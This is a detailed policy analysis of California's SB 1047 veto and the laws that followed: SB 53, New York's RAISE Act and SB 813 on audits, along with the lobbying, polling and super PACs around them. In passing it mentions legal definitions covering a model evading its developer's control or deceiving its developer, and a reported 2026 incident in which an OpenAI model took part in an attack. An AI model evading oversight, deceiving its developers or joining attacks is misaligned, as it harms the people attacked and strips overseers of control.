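Newsom did not mention open-source models, startups, fine-tuning, the shutdown requirement or audits in his veto message. Most opponents had wanted the bill to cover fewer companies or require less of them, but Newsom's worry about smaller models was a reason to widen it. The performance rule that Wiener deleted in June would have covered some of the cheaper models Newsom worried about, though probably not a specialised biology model that scored poorly on general benchmarks. Widening the bill to meet Newsom's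 objection would have revived the startups' complaint.

### Should the law have regulated uses instead?

On a sympathetic reading, Newsom wanted the law to regulate AI by its uses, as Ng and Howard did. One model can help with homework and also help an insurer decide whether to pay for an operation, and the second use needs more scrutiny. That month Newsom signed SB 1120, which, according to UCSF's *Governor Newsom Announces New AI Safety Initiatives* (2024), requires health insurers that use AI in such decisions to base them on the patient's own medical history and circumstances. The insurer knows the patient and makes the decision, so the state can hold it responsible regardless of the model's size.

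Regulating uses works less well for the disasters that SB 1047 was meant to prevent. Astral Codex Ten gave the example of terrorists fine-tuning one of Meta's models. A law on uses would put the duty on the terrorists, who would ignore it. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, objected that a developer can tell people what not to do with an unsafe system but cannot make them obey. This objection is strongest for deliberate attacks. A power company that uses AI to run its grid would probably comply with a law on uses, which might prevent an accident.

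Some supporters did not believe Newsom's reasons. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anybody wanted to reject the bill for regulating too few small models, and Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* called the logic "nonsensical" because a broader bill would have had even less chance of passing. A fairer reading, in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, was that Newsom did not object to the bill for being too weak. His veto message supports this reading, since he objected to using model size as the test and did not ask for the same duties to cover more models.

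Newsom's record on other bills only partly supports the sympathetic reading. The day before he vetoed SB 1047, he announced his veto of a bill that would have required a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks. He had vetoed a similar bill in 2023. He also vetoed a ban on arming robots, even though the robot maker Boston Dynamics had co-sponsored it. He wanted an exemption for the police, according to a CalMatters story in CALÓ News. Both bills regulated particular dangerous uses. Newsom gave specific reasons for each veto, but the vetoes show that he did not always sign bills that regulated uses.

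### Worry about California's industry

Newsom had expressed doubts about AI regulation months before the veto. At an AI event in San Francisco on 29 May, he warned that California could end up in a "perilous position" if it over-regulated, and said he didn't want to "cede this space to other states or other countries", as White (2024) reported in *Gavin Newsom warns against perils of over-regulating AI*. He spoke eight days after the Senate first passed SB 1047, and before Y Combinator's letter, Li's article or any of the statements from Congress.

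He returned to the subject on 17 September at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce. According to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024), he said of California's lead in AI, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." He said he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and described some of the other AI bills awaiting his decision as "more surgical".

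Newsom also had to protect the state budget. California relies heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, so its revenue rises and falls with the technology industry. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, said in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (White and Korte, 2024) that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill that this industry opposed so strongly. He had this reason for caution even without lobbying, although lobbyists could exaggerate the risk to the budget.

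Newsom signed other AI bills that season, including rules on digital copies of performers and, as Foley's *Decoding California Recent AI Laws* (2024) noted, on disclosure of the data used to train AI models. These laws fit his stated preference for dealing with known risks. They also fit a less flattering explanation, that he signed the bills the industry could accept and vetoed the one it feared most.

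However, Newsom did not always side with the industry. In the same session, he signed SB 976, which restricts "addictive" social media feeds for children, although Chamber of Progress and NetChoice opposed it. NetChoice had also sued to block a children's privacy law he signed in 2022, and he complained to technology executives about the lawsuit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). He may have defied these trade associations because child safety had more public appeal or because he thought social media rules threatened California's economy less.

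### Lobbyists, donors and Democratic allies

Google had the largest lobbying figure from that summer, but most of the money went towards opposing other bills. It spent $10.7 million on lobbying in California from July to September, nearly 90 times as much as in the same months of 2023. CalMatters reported that $9.75 million of this went to two organisations that advertised against bills to make technology platforms pay for news. That left less than $1 million for everything else, and Google was lobbying on more than 30 bills. Wiener said that Google's campaign against SB 1047 was "not a tidal wave of activity" at the Capitol and took place mostly online.

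Google also gave $107,500 to state politicians on 13 September, while SB 1047 was on Newsom's desk. The money went to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor, none of whom had the power to sign or veto the bill.

Personal access is a more plausible route of influence. Lovely wrote in The American Prospect, citing Fast Company, that Andreessen Horowitz hired the lobbyist Jason Kinney to press Newsom for a veto. Newsom was a friend of Kinney's and had attended his birthday dinner during the pandemic, in breach of the state's own Covid rules. Y Combinator hired its first California lobbyist, who also had close ties to the governor. Bloomberg's *Startups Get Their Own DC Advocate With Y Combinator’s Luther Lowe* (2024) credited Lowe with orchestrating a pressure campaign in the state, for which some people in Silicon Valley quietly thanked him after the veto.

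Ron Conway, an early investor in many technology companies, opposed the bill and was an important donor to Newsom. He and more than half a dozen other technology executives and investors each gave over $100,000 to help Newsom keep his office in the 2021 recall election. Astral Codex Ten said Conway gave $200,000 and was probably at the top of the list of people to whom Newsom owed favours. But Conway had also supported Wiener, who carried on with the bill despite Conway's opposition.

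Such ties show that opponents could get a hearing, but the bill's supporters had access as well. KQED's *California Blinks* reported that industry insiders on both sides lobbied the governor's office heavily, as did Hollywood celebrities. Backstage at Dreamforce, Newsom watched two leading AI figures argue for and against the bill. He later joked that a decision like this one "depends on who the last person on the call was". The joke suggests that he wanted to appear undecided, and possibly that he was undecided.

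The House Democrats' letters made it politically easier for Newsom to veto the bill, whether or not he accepted their argument for federal regulation. Pelosi, who was close to him, praised the veto less than an hour after he announced it.

Lovely also reported that three of these Democrats, Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna, had together received about $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, their investors and other software companies whose trade groups opposed the bill. The total included gifts from employees and covered only each member's 20 largest sources of contributions. Large technology companies would probably be among the largest sources for anyone who represents Silicon Valley, so the figure is better evidence of a long relationship with the industry than of payment for a letter.

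Newsom's national ambitions may have given donors another way to influence him. Catie Stewart, a consultant who had worked for Wiener, told White and Korte that offending technology donors was "a scary thing" for someone considering a presidential run. KQED noted that any such plans were presumably on hold while Kamala Harris was the Democratic candidate. Term limits barred Newsom from running for governor again, so national donors and voters mattered more to his future than the next state election. He would still have had to decide whether a veto would help him nationally, since the available polling suggested that most voters liked the bill.

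### What the polls asked

Polls on SB 1047 gave very different results depending on who paid for them. The bill's sponsors commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) and a national YouGov poll, which Economic Security Project Action announced in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, conducted its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) in July and polled Californians again in early August. The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a survey by the polling firm Bold Decision, which Rosenblatt (2024) described in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*.

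Critics had complained about the questions in AIPI's earlier polls, so AIPI wrote the questions for the last poll in the table with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who opposed the bill. AIPI published the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

| Date in 2024 | Sponsor or promoter, and pollster | Respondents | Result |
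|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm; David Binder Research | 800 likely California voters | 77% support |
| July | AIPI | California voters | 59% support, 20% oppose |
| Early August | AIPI | California voters | 65% support, 25% oppose |
| 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce; Bold Decision | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% support, 46% oppose |
| Late August | AIPI | California voters | 70% support |
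| 11–13 September | Economic Security Project Action; YouGov | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | 80% wanted Newsom to sign |
| 13–14 September | AIPI with Dean Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% support, 25% oppose |

The May question described safety tests that would stop AI from shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons. It gave no argument against the bill, so 77 percent probably overstates support for it. AIPI's July question was more balanced because it mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons but also the worry that such laws would hurt small and open-source developers most.

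Bold Decision asked a much more slanted question. It told people that the bill would make "small startup companies" pay potentially "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California, but gave them no reason to support the bill. But a first fine could have reached $20 million only if the model had cost about $200 million to train, far more than a small startup could afford. Wiener called the question the most "manipulative push poll question" he had ever seen. A spokeswoman for the Chamber told Lovely that it came directly from the bill's language. Fewer than half of the respondents opposed the bill, even after hearing the question.

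The joint poll is the best guide to public opinion because a supporter and an opponent of the bill agreed on the wording. Its first question described the bill's audits, new state board and civil suits. It then gave opponents' warning that the law could harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry, and then supporters' fears about cyberattacks and biological weapons. It did not mention lost jobs or companies leaving the state, arguments that might have persuaded more people to oppose the bill.

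The supporters' lead, 37 points earlier in the poll, shrank in later questions. When the pollsters set out more arguments from each side, 54 percent agreed with the supporters and 28 percent with the opponents. When they named prominent people and groups on each side, including Musk and Hinton for the bill and Pelosi against it, the split was 48 to 33. The decline suggests that many people had no firm view. It does not show that Pelosi's opposition changed anyone's mind, because the questions differed in more than the names.

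Question wording also affected answers about federal regulation. In Bold Decision's survey, 51 percent preferred federal policies and 25 percent preferred state ones. In the joint poll, where the question was whether California should take the lead if Congress remained inactive, 47 percent said it should and 34 percent wanted only federal regulation. Each side could therefore tell Newsom that the public agreed with it.

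### Why a majority may not have been enough

A poll counts every respondent equally, but politicians also care how many people will act on their opinions. Suppose a million voters divide as they did in the joint poll, with 620,000 in favour and 250,000 against. If signing the bill would lead one supporter in 1,000 to vote for the governor and one opponent in 200 to vote against him, he gains 620 votes and loses 1,250. He loses more votes than he gains by signing whenever opponents are more than about two and a half times as likely as supporters to act. This calculation leaves out donations and lobbying, which organised opponents can supply more easily than scattered voters can.

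AIPI acknowledged that AI was a less salient political issue than others. David Binder Research found that 55 percent of voters strongly supported the bill after hearing a favourable description of it. After Bold Decision's hostile description, 21 percent strongly opposed the bill and 11 percent strongly supported it. Strong opinions that depend so much on how a pollster describes the bill are unlikely to decide many votes months later.

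The bill's benefits were also diffuse in Wilson's sense, while founders and investors thought they knew what they would lose. Voters told pollsters they would blame Newsom for a future AI catastrophe, according to Transformer, but he could reasonably expect to leave office before one happened.

Supporters were still organised enough to get the bill through the legislature comfortably, so the opposition was strong enough to affect the outcome only when the decision passed to a single politician, Newsom, who already leaned towards its position.

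### How much can one veto prove?

Newsom warned about over-regulation in a speech in May, before most of the bill's best-known opponents had spoken. This suggests that the summer campaign did not turn a sympathetic governor against the bill. But trade associations had opposed it since February, and he had been close to the industry for decades, so the speech does not show how much of his view was his own conviction and how much he had learned from friends and donors.

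Newsom's handling of the bill raises further doubt about his stated reasons. Wiener told KQED that the governor's office did not engage with his office while the legislature was considering the bill. Newsom said he had offered amendments to the truck bill, so he could also have asked Wiener to reconsider the size threshold. His silence may mean that the threshold was not his main concern, or that he had not yet decided what he thought of a technical bill. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, favoured an explanation like the second. He told KQED that people in Sacramento who could not predict the bill's effects might have heard the industry's warnings and concluded that "maybe the safer step is just vetoing".

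A year later, Newsom signed a law on frontier models, which the Office of the Governor of California (2025) presented as a balance between safety and growth. Like SB 1047, the law used a threshold of 10^26 operations, so he probably did not reject SB 1047 simply because it selected models by size. His signature also shows that he would not veto every frontier AI law. But the later law placed lighter requirements on developers, so he could have signed it because he found it better or because fewer powerful people objected.

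Most likely, Newsom already doubted the bill, and opposition from investors, founders, large companies and House Democrats made a veto politically safe. White and Korte called the veto one of his least surprising moves of the year. If they were right, the opposition may have affected how easily he could defend the veto more than whether he issued it. These groups all pressed him in the same few weeks, so their separate effects can't be measured, and nobody can know what he would have done without the campaign.

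## Did the narrower laws that followed meet less opposition?

Fewer than half as many organisations registered against SB 53, Wiener's next bill, as against SB 1047. Wiener based SB 53 on a report by three experts whom Newsom had asked to advise California on regulating AI in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. One of them, Fei-Fei Li, had warned that SB 1047 would harm academic research. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and New York adopted a similar law that December. Both laws left out most of the provisions that people had attacked in 2024. Better drafting may explain the weaker opposition, but so may changes in AI models, company practices and national politics.

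### What the expert group recommended

Li led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out the group's conclusions in June 2025 without taking a position on any bill. Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had supported SB 1047, reviewed the draft, as did Ion Stoica, who had opposed it.

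The report argued that legislators can have evidence of a harm before it happens. People can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode, and simulations, safety tests and the history of other industries can also inform a law. In 2024, NetChoice had dismissed the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent as "entirely theoretical". That objection was harder to make after a group led by one of the bill's best-known critics endorsed acting on predictions.

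The group called its approach "trust but verify". Developers would publish how they manage risks, and outsiders would check those disclosures. Bommasani and colleagues cited a 2024 index of 14 major developers, which scored an average of 31 percent for openness about their risk mitigations. They wanted legal protection for independent researchers, because many companies' terms of service forbid safety testing. They also proposed a system for reporting incidents, and suggested protecting whistleblowers who report dangers that don't involve lawbreaking. The report's eight principles did not include a shutdown requirement or a ban on releasing dangerous models.

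### SB 53 and SB 1047 compared

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) described the new bill as "very light-touch". The bill addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

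| Provision | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models that took over 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing | Models that took over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Publication | Redacted safety protocol and audit report | Safety framework, and a report on each new model |
| Releasing a model | Forbidden if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban, but a large developer must follow its own framework |
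| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Liability | Duty to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | No such duty |
| Shutdown | Required | Not required |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Maximum penalties for developers | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent; only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation; no harm necessary |
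| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Cloud providers | Had to identify large customers and be able to cut them off | No duties |
| CalCompute | Plan due in January 2026, if funded | Plan due in January 2027, if funded |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says the whistleblower rules cover contractors, but the committee's analysis records that legislators removed contractors from the rules in September 2025.

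SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to explain how the developer identifies and responds to catastrophic risks and how it protects unreleased weights, among other things, but the state doesn't decide what the answers should be. Anthropic had asked for something close to this in July 2024, but it had also wanted shared liability for catastrophes, which SB 53 leaves out. The law firm Latham & Watkins noted that the law imposes no "downstream liability" on developers.

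In the earlier open-weight example, suppose the developer of the $150 million model has more than $500 million in revenue, and its own tests show that the model could help someone build a biological weapon once its refusals are removed. SB 1047 would have stopped it from publishing the weights. SB 53 lets it publish them if its framework allows this and it discloses a summary of the assessment. If it publishes them against its framework, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation would have been $15 million, but only once harm or an imminent threat had occurred. A developer with revenue below $500 million needs no framework under SB 53.

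SB 53 could eventually reach smaller companies than SB 1047 would have, because it has no minimum training cost. If the price of computing halves every two years, a startup will be able to buy 10^26 operations for $20 million before 2030. It would then have to publish a short description of its model, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, whereas the final SB 1047 would have exempted it. Yet no startup appears on the committee's list of SB 53's opponents. This suggests that founders cared more about a law's requirements than about whether it covered them, or that they had not done this calculation.

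### Who supported SB 53 and who still objected

By June 2024, 19 organisations had registered against SB 1047 and two more opposed it unless Wiener amended it. In September 2025, five organisations were registered against SB 53 and four more opposed it unless amended. The associations for fuel retailers, title insurers and traffic barricade suppliers were no longer listed as opponents. More than 50 organisations supported SB 53, including Anthropic, several parents' and children's groups, and the University of California. The bill would place CalCompute at the university if possible, which gave the university its own reason to support it, so its support doesn't show that the researchers who signed the 2024 statement had changed their minds.

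The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59–7, according to PolicyRisk's *SB 53*, compared with 48–16 for SB 1047. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), prepared before the roll call was available, lists the Assembly vote as 45–7. The final Senate vote was nearly the same as the year before, with 29 ayes and 8 noes for SB 53, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and 30 ayes and 9 noes for SB 1047.

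Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only cautious support, went furthest in backing SB 53. In its letter of support, the company contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year and said the bill would formalise what Anthropic and other leading developers already did.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1047 but took an "oppose unless amended" position on SB 53. In a joint letter with the trade groups TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, it argued that employees already had enough whistleblower protection and that the 15-day reporting deadline was too inflexible. It also asked for 60 days to correct violations and complained that a "possible paperwork error" could cost $1 million. These objections concerned the provisions left in the narrower bill. On paperwork errors, that bill was stricter than SB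 1047, which would not have fined a developer for a harmless one.

The coalition's main objection, that SB 53 exempted small developers, is harder to explain by the bill's design. In 2024 the Chamber had complained about SB 1047's cost to startups. Legislators had just raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. The coalition had some expert support, because the governor's group had warned that thresholds based on company size could miss small firms with powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek. But a bill that covered those firms would have revived the Chamber's complaint about startups.

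Chamber of Progress opposed both bills, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53 as well. Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI appear on neither side of the register. They may not have been neutral, since a company can lobby without registering a position. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that the industry had replaced its warnings about liability and jail with new complaints suited to the new bill.

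The coalition also asked the legislature to state that a developer was not responsible for models that others had substantially modified. The dispute over derivative models thus continued, but the stakes were smaller because SB 53 could at most require a developer to describe and manage the risk, whereas SB 1047 could have stopped the developer from releasing a model.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was narrowed in a similar way after the legislature passed it. The June 2025 version barred developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined that harm more narrowly than California did. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions, and those actions had to be a "substantial factor" in it.

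Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul took nearly all the time the law allowed before acting. She first proposed replacing almost all of its text with that of California's law. Legislators resisted, and on 19 December she signed the original bill after they agreed to amend it in the new year.

| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as agreed, December 2025 | SB 53 |
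|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |

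Hochul did not get everything she had asked for. New York kept the 72-hour deadline, required developers to describe their precautions "in detail", and created an office in the Department of Financial Services to be funded by large developers. In 2024, Anthropic had objected to the same deadline in SB 1047, and other critics had objected to a regulator funded by developers' fees. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support for the New York law.

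Their support suggests that a short deadline and a dedicated regulator were not enough to make these companies oppose a law once the release ban and the largest penalties were removed. It does not show which of the deleted provisions mattered most, because Hochul and the legislature removed them together. By December the companies also had to comply with a similar California law, so New York's added less work than it would have a year earlier.

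### The return of auditing

SB 1047 included annual audits, and an earlier version of SB 53 would have required them from 2030. Legislators dropped them from SB 53 in September 2025, although the governor's group had stressed independent assessment. They also removed audits from bills on health care AI and companion chatbots. By July 2026, California had not enacted any bill requiring independent audits of AI systems, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

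The committee found a possible reason in a letter that the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups had sent about Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, a bill on auditors. The groups wrote that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and had no agreed procedures or professional rules. A legal duty to have an audit would achieve little if nobody was qualified to do it. AB 1405 and State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 were meant to fill that gap. CIO Dive reported that AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

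The July version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write standards for auditors and decide which auditors could assess whether a developer did more than the law required. TechNet and the Valley Industry and Commerce Association opposed it. The Chamber opposed it unless amended, arguing that seven people could not have the expertise to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other use of AI. TechNet warned that California's rules would clash with similar plans in Ohio and Connecticut. Two of these groups had previously objected to the lack of standards for auditors. Their positions are consistent if they want international organisations to write the standards, but California would then have to wait for those organisations to act.

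Legislators then removed the commission. The version Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs the Government Operations Agency to approve "independent verification organizations" under criteria it must develop by January 2028. Developers may pay these organisations at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. No developer has to hire one or undergo an audit. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called the framework "voluntary" and said it enacted one of the expert group's main recommendations.

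The Senate passed an earlier version of SB 813 by 31–7 and accepted the final text by 37–0. Among these bills, this is the clearest case of recorded opposition disappearing after legislators removed disputed provisions. Removing them was also a large concession, since SB 1047 would have made audits compulsory.

Mandatory audits had more success in Illinois. In May 2026 the state legislature passed SB 315, which largely copies California's law but requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire independent auditors every year and publish a summary of the findings. Governor JB Pritzker signalled that he would sign it, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it publicly. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which also required annual audits, arguing that Congress should regulate frontier AI. That argument applies as much to Illinois as to California, so something besides the wording of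 an audit clause must have led OpenAI to change its position.

### Did design reduce the opposition?

The test described earlier was whether similar bills without the disputed provisions would meet less resistance, and by most measures SB 53 did. It had fewer registered opponents and fewer votes against it in the Assembly than SB 1047, and the governor signed it. SB 53 omitted the release ban, the shutdown requirement and the duty to take reasonable care, which removed most of the reasons open-source developers and startups had given for opposing SB 1047.

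Changes made while SB 53 was in the legislature give weaker support. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported that Wiener was negotiating with opponents in the technology industry in August. The September amendments dropped audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic announced its support within days, but the Chamber's coalition still opposed the bill unless amended, the same position the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had recorded for it in July. Some groups may not have had time to update their positions, but the coalition did, since its letter discusses the amendments.

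The Senate vote on SB 53 went from 37–0 in May 2025 to 29–8 that September, after legislators had made the bill milder. The vote on SB 1047 had gone from 32–1 in May 2024 to 30–9 that August. The two bills were so different that their contents probably don't explain such similar losses of support. Most of the no votes more likely came from ordinary party opposition at the end of a session.

The expert report helped Wiener apart from the content of his bill. KQED reported that he had written SB 53 to match the group's findings, which made it awkward for Newsom to reject a bill based on advice he had requested. The report was less effective with the trade associations, which quoted it when opposing SB 53. Wiener might have met more resistance to the same text if the governor had never appointed the group.

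Companies had also begun to do much of what the law would require. By 2025, most frontier developers already published safety policies and descriptions of their models, though inconsistently, and Transformer noted that most of them, though not Meta, had signed a European code that required such documents. SB 53 therefore added little to what they had to do. This was partly because Wiener chose duties that the companies already met, but the same bill would have been more of a burden in 2023. Anthropic argued that the law would still matter because without it, competition might tempt developers to cut back their safety programmes.

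Models had also become more capable, which made the risks harder to dismiss. Bommasani and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and that Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were needed. In 2024 Anthropic had argued that the state should not yet dictate precautions. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding rules under which the government could block a frontier model that failed outside testing. New capabilities probably explain more of that change than the way the bills were drafted.

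Growing public concern is a less convincing explanation, because most Californians already supported SB 1047 in the more balanced polls of 2024. But the arrival of parents' and children's groups suggests that more people were willing to organise, which matters more to a legislator than a small rise in the polls. The threat of federal preemption may also have made companies more willing to accept a mild state law that Congress could copy.

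The design explanation is most convincing for the release ban and large penalties, since major developers supported SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, which had neither. It is weakest for audits and reporting deadlines, which some of the same companies had accepted elsewhere by 2026. Design seems to have affected how strongly the trade associations objected more than whether they objected.

### What the narrower laws gave up

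SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework but requires little of what the framework promises, so a company can comply by following a weak one. Nobody outside the company has to check, and the maximum penalty for one violation is no more than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. A new laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but has few sales falls below the revenue threshold for large developers, however dangerous its model is.

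The state will also learn about fewer near misses. SB 1047 would have required a report if someone stole a model's weights and the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, such a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. SB 53 also leaves out SB 1047's whistleblower protection for contractors who test models, although they may be the first outsiders to notice a problem. The Department of Technology can recommend new definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

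SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The first official evidence on compliance is due in January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must deliver summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports, without naming companies. Published frameworks are a poor measure in the meantime, because most large developers had them before the law required them.

In 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which an OpenAI model took part in an attack involving Hugging Face. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and did the work with a model from the same family as the one in the attack. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to submit to an investigation like this. It also would not require a developer to report an attack that injured nobody, unless the damage exceeded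 $1 billion or the model had deceived its own developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

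## Did the opposing coalition outlast the bill?

Within a year of the veto, some of the investors who had fought SB 1047 were funding a national political network with more than $100 million behind it. They now wanted Congress to override state AI laws, a larger aim than they had in 2024. Published records do not show that the academics and open-source organisations who had opposed the bill joined them.

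### Leading the Future and Meta's committees

Leading the Future, the largest network of super PACs in AI, launched in August 2025. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Particle News listed the network's first backers as Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, Ron Conway, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. Andreessen Horowitz, Conway and OpenAI had all opposed SB 1047, although the Brockmans gave their own money rather than OpenAI's.

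Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that the network's main committee had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026. Four people gave more than 99 percent of it: Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and the Brockmans gave $12.5 million each. Conway gave $500,000 to the network's Democratic arm. The organisers claimed a total of more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That figure included affiliated groups such as the non-profit Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors.

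Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* describes the network's main goal as a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules. The network copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and shares a strategist with it. Fairshake built up a very large fund, spent it against candidates who wanted to regulate crypto, and rewarded friendly candidates in both parties. Leading the Future likewise has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission.

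Meta set up its own committees instead of joining. In the same month, it announced a California super PAC called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, reported $20 million in that committee and $45 million in another, American Tech Excellence, but listed both as dormant in June 2026. Meta's other two committees worked on state races in Texas and Illinois. The tracker had recorded only $1.9 million of spending by Meta's committees by then.

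### The attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, as part of Donald Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have suspended many existing laws and prevented new ones. Senate Republicans rewrote it as a condition for receiving federal broadband money, but Republican governors and state legislators objected along with Democrats. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The moratorium had more support than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass it, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose.

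By November, Republican leaders were looking for another way to pass federal preemption of state AI laws, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They did not get it into that year's defence bill. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. The order also threatened those states with the loss of some broadband money and asked White House staff to draft a preemption law for Congress. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so its effect depended on judges, Congress and how much states feared losing the money.

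The White House also pressured individual legislators. In early 2026 it urged Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah legislature, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia ran for the state Senate, criticised AI super PACs during the campaign, and won, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

The most detailed proposal in Congress came in June 2026 from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that the draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). California had removed compulsory audits from SB 53, so the federal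 draft was stricter on this point than the state law it would have suspended. House Democrats still rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group also thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Dozens of AI bills were before Congress in September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). By early December 2026, no federal statute had displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and the dispute was still about what the executive branch could do alone. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on 29 November that the Electronic Privacy Information Center had contested every federal preemption move since the previous December. Democrats had just won a House majority that seemed ready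 to regulate AI nationally, but a strict federal law could also preempt state laws.

### Who did not join

Citation Needed names no university, academic group or open-source organisation among Leading the Future's donors. This is weak evidence about what academics and open-source developers thought in 2026, and their other activities are more informative. Researchers rarely have money for super PACs, and some of the network's donors are secret.

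Fei-Fei Li later helped lead the expert group behind SB 53, and Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI registered no position on that bill. In December 2024 Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Fortune (2024) that she was concerned that the fight over SB 1047 had fragmented the AI community. She wanted more research on AI risks, more openness about how companies design models, and better monitoring after release. Her proposals were much closer to what California enacted in 2025 than to a moratorium.

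The House Democrats also split from the investors. California's delegation objected to the moratorium in 2025, so the campaign for preemption lacked the support of opponents of SB 1047 who had made its veto politically easier.

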